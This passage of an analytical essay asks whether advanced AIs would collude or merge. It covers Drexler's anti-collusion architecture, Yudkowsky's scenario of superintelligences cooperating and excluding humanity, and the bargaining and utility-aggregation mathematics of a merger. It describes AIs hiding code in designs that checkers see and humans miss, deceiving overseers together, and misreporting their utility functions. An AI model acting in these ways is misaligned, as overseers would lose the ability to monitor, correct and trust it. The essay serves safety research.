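Limits on communication make it harder for AIs to agree on a plan, and without a shared clock they cannot time their actions together. Repeated interaction helps agents collude because they can reward or punish each other in later rounds, but an AI that starts each problem with no memory of the last one cannot do this. An AI that would deceive its overseers only alongside other AIs has to know that the others exist, that they would join in, and that they expect it to join in too. Auditors could also restart a saved copy of an AI many times and vary the question, which would make some kinds of deception unwise.

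In the 2025 version, Drexler builds these conditions into an "agency architecture". Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, on budget and on schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Large human organisations already operate this way. But the arrangement requires people to be able to judge objections. If one critic in twenty objects to a plan, people have to decide whether that critic is right, on a subject that every AI involved understands better than they do.

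Current models do not fit the conditions neatly. Large language models learn from a large share of the text ever written, so they have much knowledge in common. Companies deploy them over the internet, where it is hard to restrict who communicates with whom. Copies of one model may also have no reason to betray each other. Drexler answers that such examples only show that one safeguard out of six can fail in some systems. Drexler is attacking the claim that superintelligent AIs will always collude, and a single workable design is enough to refute it. That logic is sound, but an overseer has to choose a particular design, so it matters how likely each one is to fail.

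Experiments with pricing agents give Drexler's conditions some support, though the kind of diversity matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a difference in model size alone did not meaningfully deter collusion and could even reinforce it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A difference in patience weakened collusion, but prices stayed above the competitive level. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, also worked. Two patient agents with this instruction set prices 29 per cent below the competitive level. Without it, patient pairs priced 22 per cent above that level with one model and 57 per cent above it with another. But an instruction works only on models that follow it, and Drexler wants a design that is safe with models that might not. Researchers still lack a systematic way to apply methods against human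 collusion to AI, so *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) sorts those methods and matches them to measures for AI.

### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks arrangements like Drexler's would fail against AIs much smarter than people. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that all have different utility functions. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is that the 20 cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, since humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join the deal. The AIs can gain from cooperating as long as their goals are not exact opposites.

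In Yudkowsky's example, two AIs have secret goals. One wants staples and designs nanotechnology, and the other wants paperclips and checks the designs for safety. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and a checker able to verify this commitment would approve them. Alternatively, the designer could hide code in its design that the checker could see but humans couldn't. This code would create a new superintelligence that divides the universe between the two AIs, much as Consensus-1 would. Restricting communication would not prevent this, because the offer is in the design, which the checker has to read.

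Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about this in an online discussion. Yudkowsky said that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is hubris to think you can make them betray each other, because they may well find a strategy you missed. Drexler did not accept this as an argument against the actual proposal, which specifies the conditions the AIs work under. He said that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a milder version of this complaint in 2015, when he wrote that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He thought that some possible set of 20 superintelligences surely includes a defector, but that the outcome depends on which AIs people can actually produce with present training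 methods, and in time.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a superintelligence is. Yudkowsky pictures agents with lasting goals for the world, while Drexler thinks of intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, which a system can have without being such an agent. A language model learns to predict text and can simulate many characters without adopting any of their aims. If an AI wants nothing beyond its present task, it has nothing to gain from an alliance. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly. This fits Drexler's picture of current systems, but we can infer little from it about AIs that companies might train to pursue goals over months or years.

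Drexler also considers a worst case in which the AIs do have dangerous goals and each infers, from very little information, that others like it exist. He argues that AIs this clever would also infer the existence of AIs unlike themselves, including judges and competitors, and would see that deception was risky. This seems too quick, because each AI's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It does better to collude if they all expect collusion, but to be honest if they all expect exposure. Intelligence alone does not determine which they will expect, but if they could read each other's code, they might be able to settle on the expectation that suits them. This part of the dispute depends on whether code-reading agents can rely on each other even in a single decision, without the threat of later punishment.

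Yudkowsky was willing to believe that relatively weak AIs could be kept from cooperating, but asked what anyone would do with them before stronger AIs arrived, perhaps six months later. Drexler answered that they could excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks. He said people could use them to build strong defences first, so that whatever more powerful AIs later planned would have little effect. Another participant doubted that careful developers would finish in time, and guessed that they would need at least 100 times the resources going into general systems.

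Yudkowsky also thought that having AIs spy on one another was dangerous in itself, because the AIs would have to think constantly about minds and deception. He thought it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that ends the whole project if the AI starts thinking about minds at all.

### Large ensembles and two-player contests

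Some researchers accept part of each argument. One found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but agreed with Yudkowsky about an unconstrained game between two players. This researcher expects the probability of collusion in such a game to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent, and gave the example of debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.

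Debate is a poor design by Drexler's own conditions because it has only two actors, which are often copies of the same model, and each sees everything the other says. Its advantages are that one honest debater can expose the other and that only one of them can win. But rewarding two AIs for opposite results does not necessarily give them opposite goals, and Yudkowsky thinks giving them opposite goals would take far more control over utility functions than present methods allow. A larger and more varied ensemble avoids several of these problems, unless its members reason so similarly that they reach the same decision anyway. Whether they would depends on whether agents need to merge to act as one.

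The same researcher also favours giving AIs less to collude about. Branch and bound, for example, searches for the best solution to a problem by discarding whole groups of options once it has proved that they cannot contain the best one. An AI can suggest where to look first, and good suggestions make the search much faster, but the proofs do not depend on them. Two colluding AIs could therefore waste time but could not make the method return a wrong answer. This safeguard works only for problems that people can state precisely enough for a computer to check the solution.

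## Can two goals be combined into one?

A joint successor needs a rule that covers every choice it might face, including those on which its makers disagree. Dai proposed a weighted sum of the makers' utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi had proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the rule must take this form.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wanted to know how a society should rank its options, but the theorem applies to any group that wants a single ranking. It has three conditions:

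- Each party's preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Besides completeness and transitivity, these include independence: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are diluted with the same chance of some third gamble. The fourth, continuity, rules out infinitely strong preferences.
- The joint agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The joint agent respects unanimity. If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the joint agent, and if some party also finds it better, so does the joint agent.

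The joint utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' own functions, give or take a constant. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, puts this more compactly: the joint function is "affine" in the others. For two parties it is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example of dividing fruit between two people to show why the joint utility is a sum. The same argument works for the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker. Suppose each cares only about whether its own factory gets built, and let the joint utility of building neither be 0. In one gamble, a fair coin decides whether both factories are built or neither is. In another, the coin decides which one is built. Both gambles give each party a 50 per cent chance of getting its factory, so each is indifferent between them, and the joint agent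 must be indifferent too. Half the joint utility of building both factories therefore equals half the joint utility of building only the paperclip factory plus half the joint utility of building only the thumbtack factory. Doubling both sides shows that the joint utility of building both is the sum of the joint utilities of building each one alone.

Rules that look fairer than a sum can lead to choices that both parties oppose. Suppose the joint agent tries to maximise the score of whichever party does worse, and it must choose between an outcome that gives each party 15 for certain and a coin toss that gives one party 40 and the other nothing. Both parties prefer the toss, which is worth 20 to each on average. The joint agent picks the certain 15, because one party ends up with nothing whichever way the coin falls. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog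 post about an AI that serves many people, uses this kind of failure to argue for the weighted sum, since an AI that follows any other rule may make a choice that everyone it serves opposes.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and others denied that it does, and a standard objection is that utility numbers describe preferences and may not measure well-being. The dispute matters little for a merger of AIs, since each AI wants its own preferences satisfied and need not care whether the numbers measure anything else.

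The theorem does not determine the weights, and even "equal weights" has no clear meaning, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A paperclip maker that scores 1 for each paperclip has the same preferences as one that scores 10, but in a sum with equal weights the second counts ten times as much. The theorem also takes the list of parties as given. If every party received the same weight, an AI could double its influence by splitting into two copies before the deal. So the parties must bargain over both the weights and who counts as a party.

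### A gain that a treaty could also capture

Suppose two agents, A and B, have two materials to share, with ten units of each. Each unit of the first material is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and each unit of the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B.

| Plan | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Split both materials evenly | 20 | 20 |
| Give each agent the material it uses best | 30 | 30 |
| Give A everything | 40 | 0 |
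| Give B everything | 0 | 40 |

A joint successor that weighted the two goals equally would use each material for the goal it suits, and both would score 30 instead of 20. It would do the same if the weight on A's goal were anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, a unit of the first material adds 3w to the weighted total when used for A's goal and 1 − w when used for B's, so it goes to A whenever w is above one quarter. By the same reasoning, the second material goes to B whenever w is below three quarters.

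But the agents do not need a successor to get this gain. Starting from the even split, A can swap a unit of the second material for a unit of the first. Each swap raises both scores by 2, so after five swaps both agents have 30. They can swap one unit at a time, so neither risks more than one unit if the other cheats. The extra 10 points come from coordination, not from merging as such.

### Flat stretches of the frontier

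The Pareto-optimal outcomes form the Pareto frontier. Plotted with A's score on one axis and B's on the other, the frontier here is two straight lines, one from (40, 0) to (30, 30) and one from (30, 30) to (0, 40). Straight lines are a problem for weighted sums because no choice of weights makes a point between the ends of a line the single best outcome.

Suppose A is the stronger party and the two agree on 35 for A and 15 for B. This plan is Pareto-optimal, with A getting all of the first material and half of the second, but no choice of weights ensures that the successor carries it out. The plan maximises the joint function only if A's weight is three quarters and B's is one quarter. With those weights, (40, 0) and (30, 30) score 30, the same as the agreed plan, so the successor is indifferent between the agreed plan and one that leaves B with nothing. If A's weight is any higher, B gets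 nothing, and if it is slightly lower, A gets only 30.

One repair is for the successor to maximise the joint function and break ties in B's favour. This leads to (30, 30), which is one end of the flat stretch. To reach the points in between, A and B can use a lottery. Before building the successor, they toss a fair coin to decide whether it will have equal weights or serve A alone. A then expects the average of 30 and 40, which is 35, and B expects the average of 30 and 0, which is 15. Every point on a flat stretch is a mixture of its two ends, so a suitably weighted coin can reach any of them.

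Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests changing the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. In the example, one could subtract from B's score a tiny penalty that grows with the square of the score's distance from 15. The agreed plan would then rank above nearby plans, while barely changing anyone's score. Critch also warns that some points on a flat stretch may be worse for a party than its disagreement point. If B could score 10 without a deal, it would be foolish to accept weights that allow the successor to choose (40, 0).

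These repairs make it less clear what the weights are for. *A fungibility theorem*, another blog post, shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, provided that the agent can choose between policies at random. But critics pointed out in the comments that one often has to pick the policy first and work out the weights afterwards. The weights then describe a decision the parties have already made by other means. If new materials turned up, the parties might want different weights, so the old sum would not be a general statement of their agreement. The post's author replied that one set of weights is enough if the parties choose a single policy in advance for every situation they might meet. The author and Dai eventually agreed that an agent can behave as though it were maximising a function without ever computing it. So the parties might build a successor that follows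 their agreed bargaining rule directly, without a joint utility function in its program.

### Dai's puzzle and the coin toss

Combining two goals is hardest when the parties cannot divide what they want between them. In Dai's example, two AIs each need at least 60 per cent of the universe, one for paperclips and the other for staples. Suppose their successor gives the two goals equal weight, and would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, or an 89 per cent chance of reaching the staple target. Multiplying each chance by a weight of 0.5 gives paperclips 0.45 and staples 0.445, so the successor works only on paperclips. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because a small increase for staples makes it work only on staples.

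Both might accept an even chance of either goal, but the successor would never choose that itself, because the lottery's expected utility, here 0.4475, can't be higher than that of the better option. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one yet agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. In Dai's view, that theory was made for individuals and may not suit AIs that represent groups.

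In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem mentioned above, a participant credits Yudkowsky with the solution of letting a coin toss decide which utility function the new AI will have. In the example discussed there, each AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war for the universe. A fair coin gives each of them 50 per cent, and the AI they build after the toss is an ordinary maximiser of one goal. One participant granted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the parties choose the outcome themselves, the coin and the new AI only carry it out, and the new AI's utility function doesn't represent what they jointly wanted.

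This objection matters if the aim is to find a utility function that captures a compromise, but it matters much less to agents that want to avoid a war. The toss leaves one agent with one goal, and both parties expected to gain when they agreed to it. In practice, neither party must be able to predict the result, even from full knowledge of the design, or the one that expects to lose will refuse. Both must also have given up their resources before the coin lands. Otherwise the loser can still fight, as in Dai's example of the two countries and the ten-sided die. A coin toss also combines goals only in a loose sense, because one of the two goals disappears.

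### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. Dai gave an example in which they don't. Two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if spent on something else. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a combination, but not the same one. Separately, each would try its own guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merged into an AI that averaged their beliefs, it would give each guess a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge.

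*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives what the successor should do instead. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The second rule is in effect a bet on the colour, and both prefer it to an even split.

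No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can offer them both this much. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, halves it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. The cake's colour can affect the choice only when two options tie, at exactly one third or two thirds, and even then at least one of the two people expects no more than 20.

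Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy for parties with different beliefs must do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the successor has since observed:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability given to the observations

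Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 1 to 3. When the parties agree on every probability, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

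The weights on the two goals change according to Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, and the proof explains why. Suppose a hidden coin has decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the one to serve, or the world works as Bob believes and his is the one to serve. The coin's odds are the starting weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent in this situation. That agent would treat each observation as evidence about the coin, so it would come to favour the utility function of whoever predicted better. The coin is a mathematical device, and predicting better does not make anyone's goal more correct. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result for machine learning in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

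### Why a party might regret the deal

Suppose A and B hand everything to a successor that will watch the weather for two days before it shares out the two materials. A gives rain a probability of 0.8 on each day, and B gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights, which then shift toward whichever agent predicted the weather better. After one rainy day the ratio is 2 to 1, so A's weight is two thirds and the best plan is still 30 for each. After a second rainy day the ratio is 4 to 1. A's weight is then 0.8, which is above the threshold of three quarters, so A's goal gets everything. Two dry days would give everything to B, and one day of each would leave both with 30.

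By their own beliefs, A expects 35.2 from this arrangement and B expects 28.8. B could get 30 from a simple swap of materials, so it would be better off refusing the policy, even though the policy is Pareto-optimal. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a post on Critch's result, argues more generally that the shifting weights are like bets that make sense for the group but not always for each member. A self-interested party would instead ignore small changes of weight that alter no decision and take great care near the points where the whole plan changes.

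Better terms can fix this. If the starting weights are 3 to 4 in B's favour, two rainy days shift them to 3 to 1 in A's favour. The plans then tie, and a coin toss can decide between 30 each and everything for A. A now expects 32 and B expects 31.2, so both prefer the deal to a swap. Yet the materials yield no more than before, and the two scores total 40 instead of 60 whenever one goal gets everything. Both parties expect to gain only because they disagree about the weather, and they can't both be right. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

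After two days of rain, B may well have learned that its forecasts were poor, and it now faces a coin toss that could leave it with nothing. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch described a long-lived AI of this kind as settling a small bet at every step, so that a party with inaccurate beliefs keeps losing influence. Those beliefs were the only reason it joined. Critch does not recommend the rule as the right way to share an AI, and said that running the formula could lead people to accept a deal that looked excellent to all of them but ruined some of them. Critch sees a conflict between fairness and cooperation, since a rule that protected the badly informed might give the well informed too little reason to join. Critch and Russell also note that such bets help only if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after losing.

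Dai has suggested that another decision theory avoids the problem. In updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy that looks best given its original beliefs and follows it whatever it later observes. An updateless B would still lose its materials, but it would see no reason to reopen the deal. This helps only if the AIs are updateless. An agent that judges each situation by its current beliefs would want to back out, and only the earlier transfer of its resources would stop it.

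The parties could also reduce the problem by sharing evidence. Critch's result assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs, has taken them into account and still disagrees. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, Alice should want to learn it before betting against him, and might even offer some of her weight in exchange. Sharing evidence would not remove every disagreement, because the parties may have started from different assumptions, but it would stop them from betting against each other only because one has seen evidence the other hasn't.

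### Do language models have utility functions to combine?

All of these results start from utility functions, but nobody writes one into a neural network. The nearest substitute is a function fitted to a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues found such functions for language models, and larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, as Harsanyi's axioms require. They also trained simple linear predictors on the models' internal activations, which recovered the fitted utilities fairly well in larger models. These networks therefore contain the information, but this doesn't show that a separate part holds it or that it drives the model's behaviour.

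Mazeika and colleagues tried something like a merger. They simulated an assembly of citizens with varied views, combined the citizens' votes, and retrained a language model to choose as the assembly did. The retrained model showed less political bias, including in situations outside its training. This is evidence that training can install a compromise between many people's stated preferences, but it doesn't show how to extract and combine the goals of two AIs.

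Critics doubt that the answers reveal anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values language models express varied a great deal with the format of the question. If a model's ranking depends on the layout of a questionnaire, two models that merged on the basis of their fitted functions would be combining artifacts of the test. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment raises a different doubt, since their models' rankings were consistent but had no effect on how hard the models worked. A weighted sum of two functions fitted to such rankings would predict the answers that a compromise model should give, but it might not describe anything that either model was trying to bring about.

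### Blending trained networks

Engineers can also combine networks without finding a utility function at all. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded Soups*, began with copies of one pretrained model and trained each copy for a different reward, which is a score that tells the model how good its output was. They then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that training had set:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

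Moving λ from 0 to 1 gradually turned one specialist into the other. In tasks that included summarising text and generating images, the blends performed nearly as well as new models trained on each weighted sum of the rewards. Blending saved a great deal of computing because a user could choose a new compromise without further training.

This result is surprising because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. It works here because the copies started as the same model and fine-tuning changed them only slightly, so their parameters still have matching roles. The parameters of two networks that rival companies trained separately do not match in this way, and if the networks' designs differ, there may be no way to pair up their parameters for averaging.

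Later work combined outputs instead. Suppose developers train two copies of a model for rewards R₁ and R₂, and penalise each for straying from the original model. In the ideal case, the probability that a trained copy gives a reply is proportional to the original probability times exp(R/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Raise the first copy's probabilities to the power w and the second's to the power 1 − w, multiply them, and the result is proportional to

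original probability × exp((wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂)/β)

This is exactly the model that training on the weighted sum of the two rewards would have produced. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used this relation to combine models as they generate text. With three objectives weighted equally, their method earned 12.8 per cent more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. They also showed that parameter averaging can fall short of the best compromise even in ordinary cases.

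The formula looks like Harsanyi's, but it adds up rewards, which are scores that developers chose for training. A model trained to produce highly rated summaries has learned to write a certain way, but it does not necessarily want high ratings or anything else. Rewards also tend to measure only part of what somebody wants, and adding up partial scores can give bad results even when each score is accurate. One reader of *A fungibility theorem* gave the example of a person who needs both food and water and is offered either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Any weighted sum that gives food and water similar weights ranks the 1,000 units higher, but with that option the person dies of hunger or thirst within about a day instead of living for a hundred days. Merging two complete utility functions would avoid this flaw because each function would already reflect how its parts depend on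 one another.

Merging models can carry over tendencies that nobody meant to include. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on a source model's misalignment along with its skills. If future models have goals that direct their efforts, some trace of those goals might also survive merging. But the experiments measured how models respond to requests. A merged model that answers like a mixture of its two source models may still pursue one model's goal, the other's, or neither when it acts on its own over a long period.

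Two AIs that wanted a joint successor might prefer to train one from scratch on a weighted sum of two scores, one from each AI, because they would not need matching parameters or a shared ancestor. Each AI would have to write down a score that captured its whole goal, which is hard if it cannot inspect that goal. Even then, the successor might learn something other than what was intended.

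## Can agents agree on the terms of a merger?

Two AIs that could combine their goals would still have to agree on how much each goal counts. If they fail, each gets its disagreement point, which may be the expected result of a war. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since 1950, when John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible deals.

### Nash's solution

Suppose a deal gives the parties utilities u₁ and u₂, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without one. Nash's rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

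(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, provided that the parties can also agree to lotteries:

- **Pareto optimality.** The rule always picks a Pareto-optimal deal.
- **Impartiality.** Swapping the parties' positions swaps their results, so parties in identical positions get the same.
- **Independence of scale.** Restating a party's utilities in other units changes nothing. This avoids the difficulty that left "equal weights" without a clear meaning in a weighted sum.
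- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing a deal that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice.

Suppose A would win a war for the universe with a probability of 0.6, B would win otherwise, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the whole universe is worth 1, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.32. Peace saves the remaining 0.2, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. Nash's rule divides the saving equally, which gives A 0.58 and B 0.42. When both sides value their shares in proportion to size, the rule comes to

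A's share = (1 + d_A − d_B) / 2

There are also arguments for other deals in the range. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that rivals should divide what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their strength, which here means 60–40. That split would give A 0.12 of the saving and B 0.08.

### When both sides expect to win

Now let each side privately believe that it would win with a probability of 0.7. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and the two claims add up to 1.12. No division of the universe can satisfy both, so there is no deal for Nash's rule to choose. If a war destroys a fraction c of everything, and the sides put their own chances at p_A and p_B, an acceptable division exists only if

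(1 − c) × (p_A + p_B) ≤ 1

If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.25, so a little overconfidence doesn't prevent one. If each side puts its chance at 70 per cent, the estimates add up to 1.4, which is too high. A deal would become possible if war destroyed 30 per cent, because each side would then expect fighting to leave it with only 0.49 of the original total.

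The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight mainly for two reasons. They may be unable to commit to a peaceful deal, as in Dai's example of the ten-sided die. Or they may have private information, such as their military strength, and an incentive to misrepresent it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies the second problem for AI agents, using the example of a war between two countries in which the strength of one country's army is known only to that country.

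Some invented numbers show why talking may not help. Suppose B is either weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance. B knows which, while A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong. War again destroys a fifth. A strong B will not accept less than 0.48. A weak B would settle for 0.16, but it will say it is strong if that brings it more. A deal that always keeps the peace must therefore give B 0.48 in either case, leaving 0.52 for A. But B is probably weak, so A expects more than that from war:

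0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.544

No deal can prevent war in every case, even though both sides know that war is wasteful. If A can make only one offer, it does best to offer 0.16 and fight if B refuses, as a strong B will.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises the theorem, no mechanism can then secure every worthwhile trade if honesty must be in each side's interest, neither side may expect to lose by taking part, and there is no outside subsidy. The loss can be modest. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible mechanism captures about 84 per cent of the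 gains. But failing to agree does much more harm when the result is a war rather than a missed sale.

Sharing information helps only if the parties disagree because of private information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that two AIs may also start from different assumptions, perhaps because of random differences in training. One might think a threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff, and there may be no neutral way to decide which AI's starting assumptions were more reasonable.

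### Lies and threats

Nash's rule depends on each party's disagreement point, and a party can gain by misreporting it. If B persuades A that it expects 0.42 from war instead of 0.32, its share under the rule rises from 0.42 to 0.47. A has the same incentive to exaggerate. If each exaggerates by more than 0.1, their claims add up to more than the whole and they reach no deal, even though one would have benefited both.

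An agent can also get a larger share by lying about its utility function. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and both get nothing without a deal. A values its share in proportion to its size, while B values its share at the square root of its size, so each additional unit matters less to B. Nash's rule gives A two thirds and B one third. If B can convince A that it values its share the same way A does, it gets half. Researchers fit utility functions to AI models' answers, but an AI would have a reason to distort its answers if it knew they would determine its share in a merger.

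A party can also make its rival's disagreement point worse. Suppose A builds a weapon that would lower B's expected result from war by 0.2 and A's by 0.1. The disagreement point moves from 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B to 0.38 and 0.12, and A's share under Nash's rule rises from 0.58 to 0.63, even if A never uses the weapon. Any threat that would hurt the other side more than the side making it has this effect. Both sides therefore have a reason to arm, which makes a breakdown in the talks more destructive.

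An AI might instead bind itself to a demand. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If such a commitment takes time to verify, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment, but then the other would have a strong incentive to make one. Being able to read each other's code does not clearly help. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, more credible and so more attractive.

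### Rival standards of fairness

Even perfectly honest parties might disagree about which deal is fair. In the earlier example of the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker, war was worth 84 paperclips to one and 56 thumbtacks to the other, and a joint successor could make 100 of each. Nash's rule picks a slightly different plan, and other well-known rules pick others again. (The last two rules in the table depend on units, and here count one paperclip as equal to one thumbtack.)

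| Rule | What it asks for | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Largest product of gains | 100.8 | 98 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | Each gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain | 105 | 87.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | Smaller gain as large as possible | 108 | 80 |
| **Utilitarian** | Largest total | 100 | 100 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party 37.5 per cent of the most it could gain over war by taking everything. Those maximum gains are 56 paperclips for one party and 84 thumbtacks for the other. The rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives but, unlike Nash's rule, guarantees that no party loses when the available outcomes improve. Both conditions sound reasonable, but no rule in the table meets every condition that economists have proposed.

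Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how separately trained agents cooperate when they have learned different standards. In one bargaining game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1, which is the larger total. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, which is more equal. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Independently trained agents usually cooperated in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to do so. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners that had learned the same standard and much worse with partners that had learned a different one. In a second bargaining game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a more equal division for cheating and punished it.

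Agents that could switch between several standards did much better, and failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. But an agent willing to follow either standard followed whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. Developers who foresee this may prefer to make their agents stubborn. These were small agents trained on simple games, so the results show how the problem can arise but are weak evidence of how often advanced AIs would run into it.

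Greater intelligence may not make it easier for agents to agree on terms. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that choosing a standard of fairness is itself a bargaining problem, because each standard favours somebody, and that choosing a method for selecting the standard raises the same difficulty. It suggests that today's developers may be better placed to agree than their AIs will be later, because the developers know less about which arrangement would favour them. Developers could also avoid bargaining between AIs by building one system together.

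Agreement is not guaranteed, but judging by the table, an agent that could still change its mind would usually do better to accept the other's standard than to fight. The paperclip maker gains at least 16 paperclips over war under every rule, and the choice of rule changes its gain by at most 8. The thumbtack maker gains at least 24 thumbtacks, and the choice of rule changes its gain by at most 20. The danger comes from agents that have bound themselves to refuse terms they consider unfair, perhaps to stop others from exploiting them.

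### Simulated wars and conditional disclosure

Two AIs that disagree about who would win a war could simulate it together. The result might bring their estimates closer. They could also agree in advance to honour the simulated outcome instead of fighting, an idea discussed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 from a simulated war, which destroys nothing, and only 0.56 from a real one. Both therefore prefer the simulation, even though no fixed division would satisfy them both. Rolling a die would not work as well, because they would first have to agree on the odds.

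But this proposal also depends on truthful disclosure, because the simulation must include the forces that each side really has. A secret weapon counts only if its owner reveals it, which may make it useless. If the simulation relies on each side's own account, both have a reason to exaggerate. The loser must also be unable to go to war anyway.

Economists have found that being able to prove one's strength is often enough to make nearly everyone disclose it, because strong parties show what they have and everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an exception. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors sent to assess its army would also learn which place, and Country 1 could then launch a sneak attack. A strong Country 2 may therefore hide its strength and end up at war.

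Their remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other's program will do the same and will carry out its part of an agreed plan. If the other program fails this test, the agent withholds its information and acts to hold down the other's payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each side at least what it could expect if punished this way. In the numerical example above, B could safely prove its strength, and A could avoid war by offering 0.48 to a strong B and 0.16 to a weak one.

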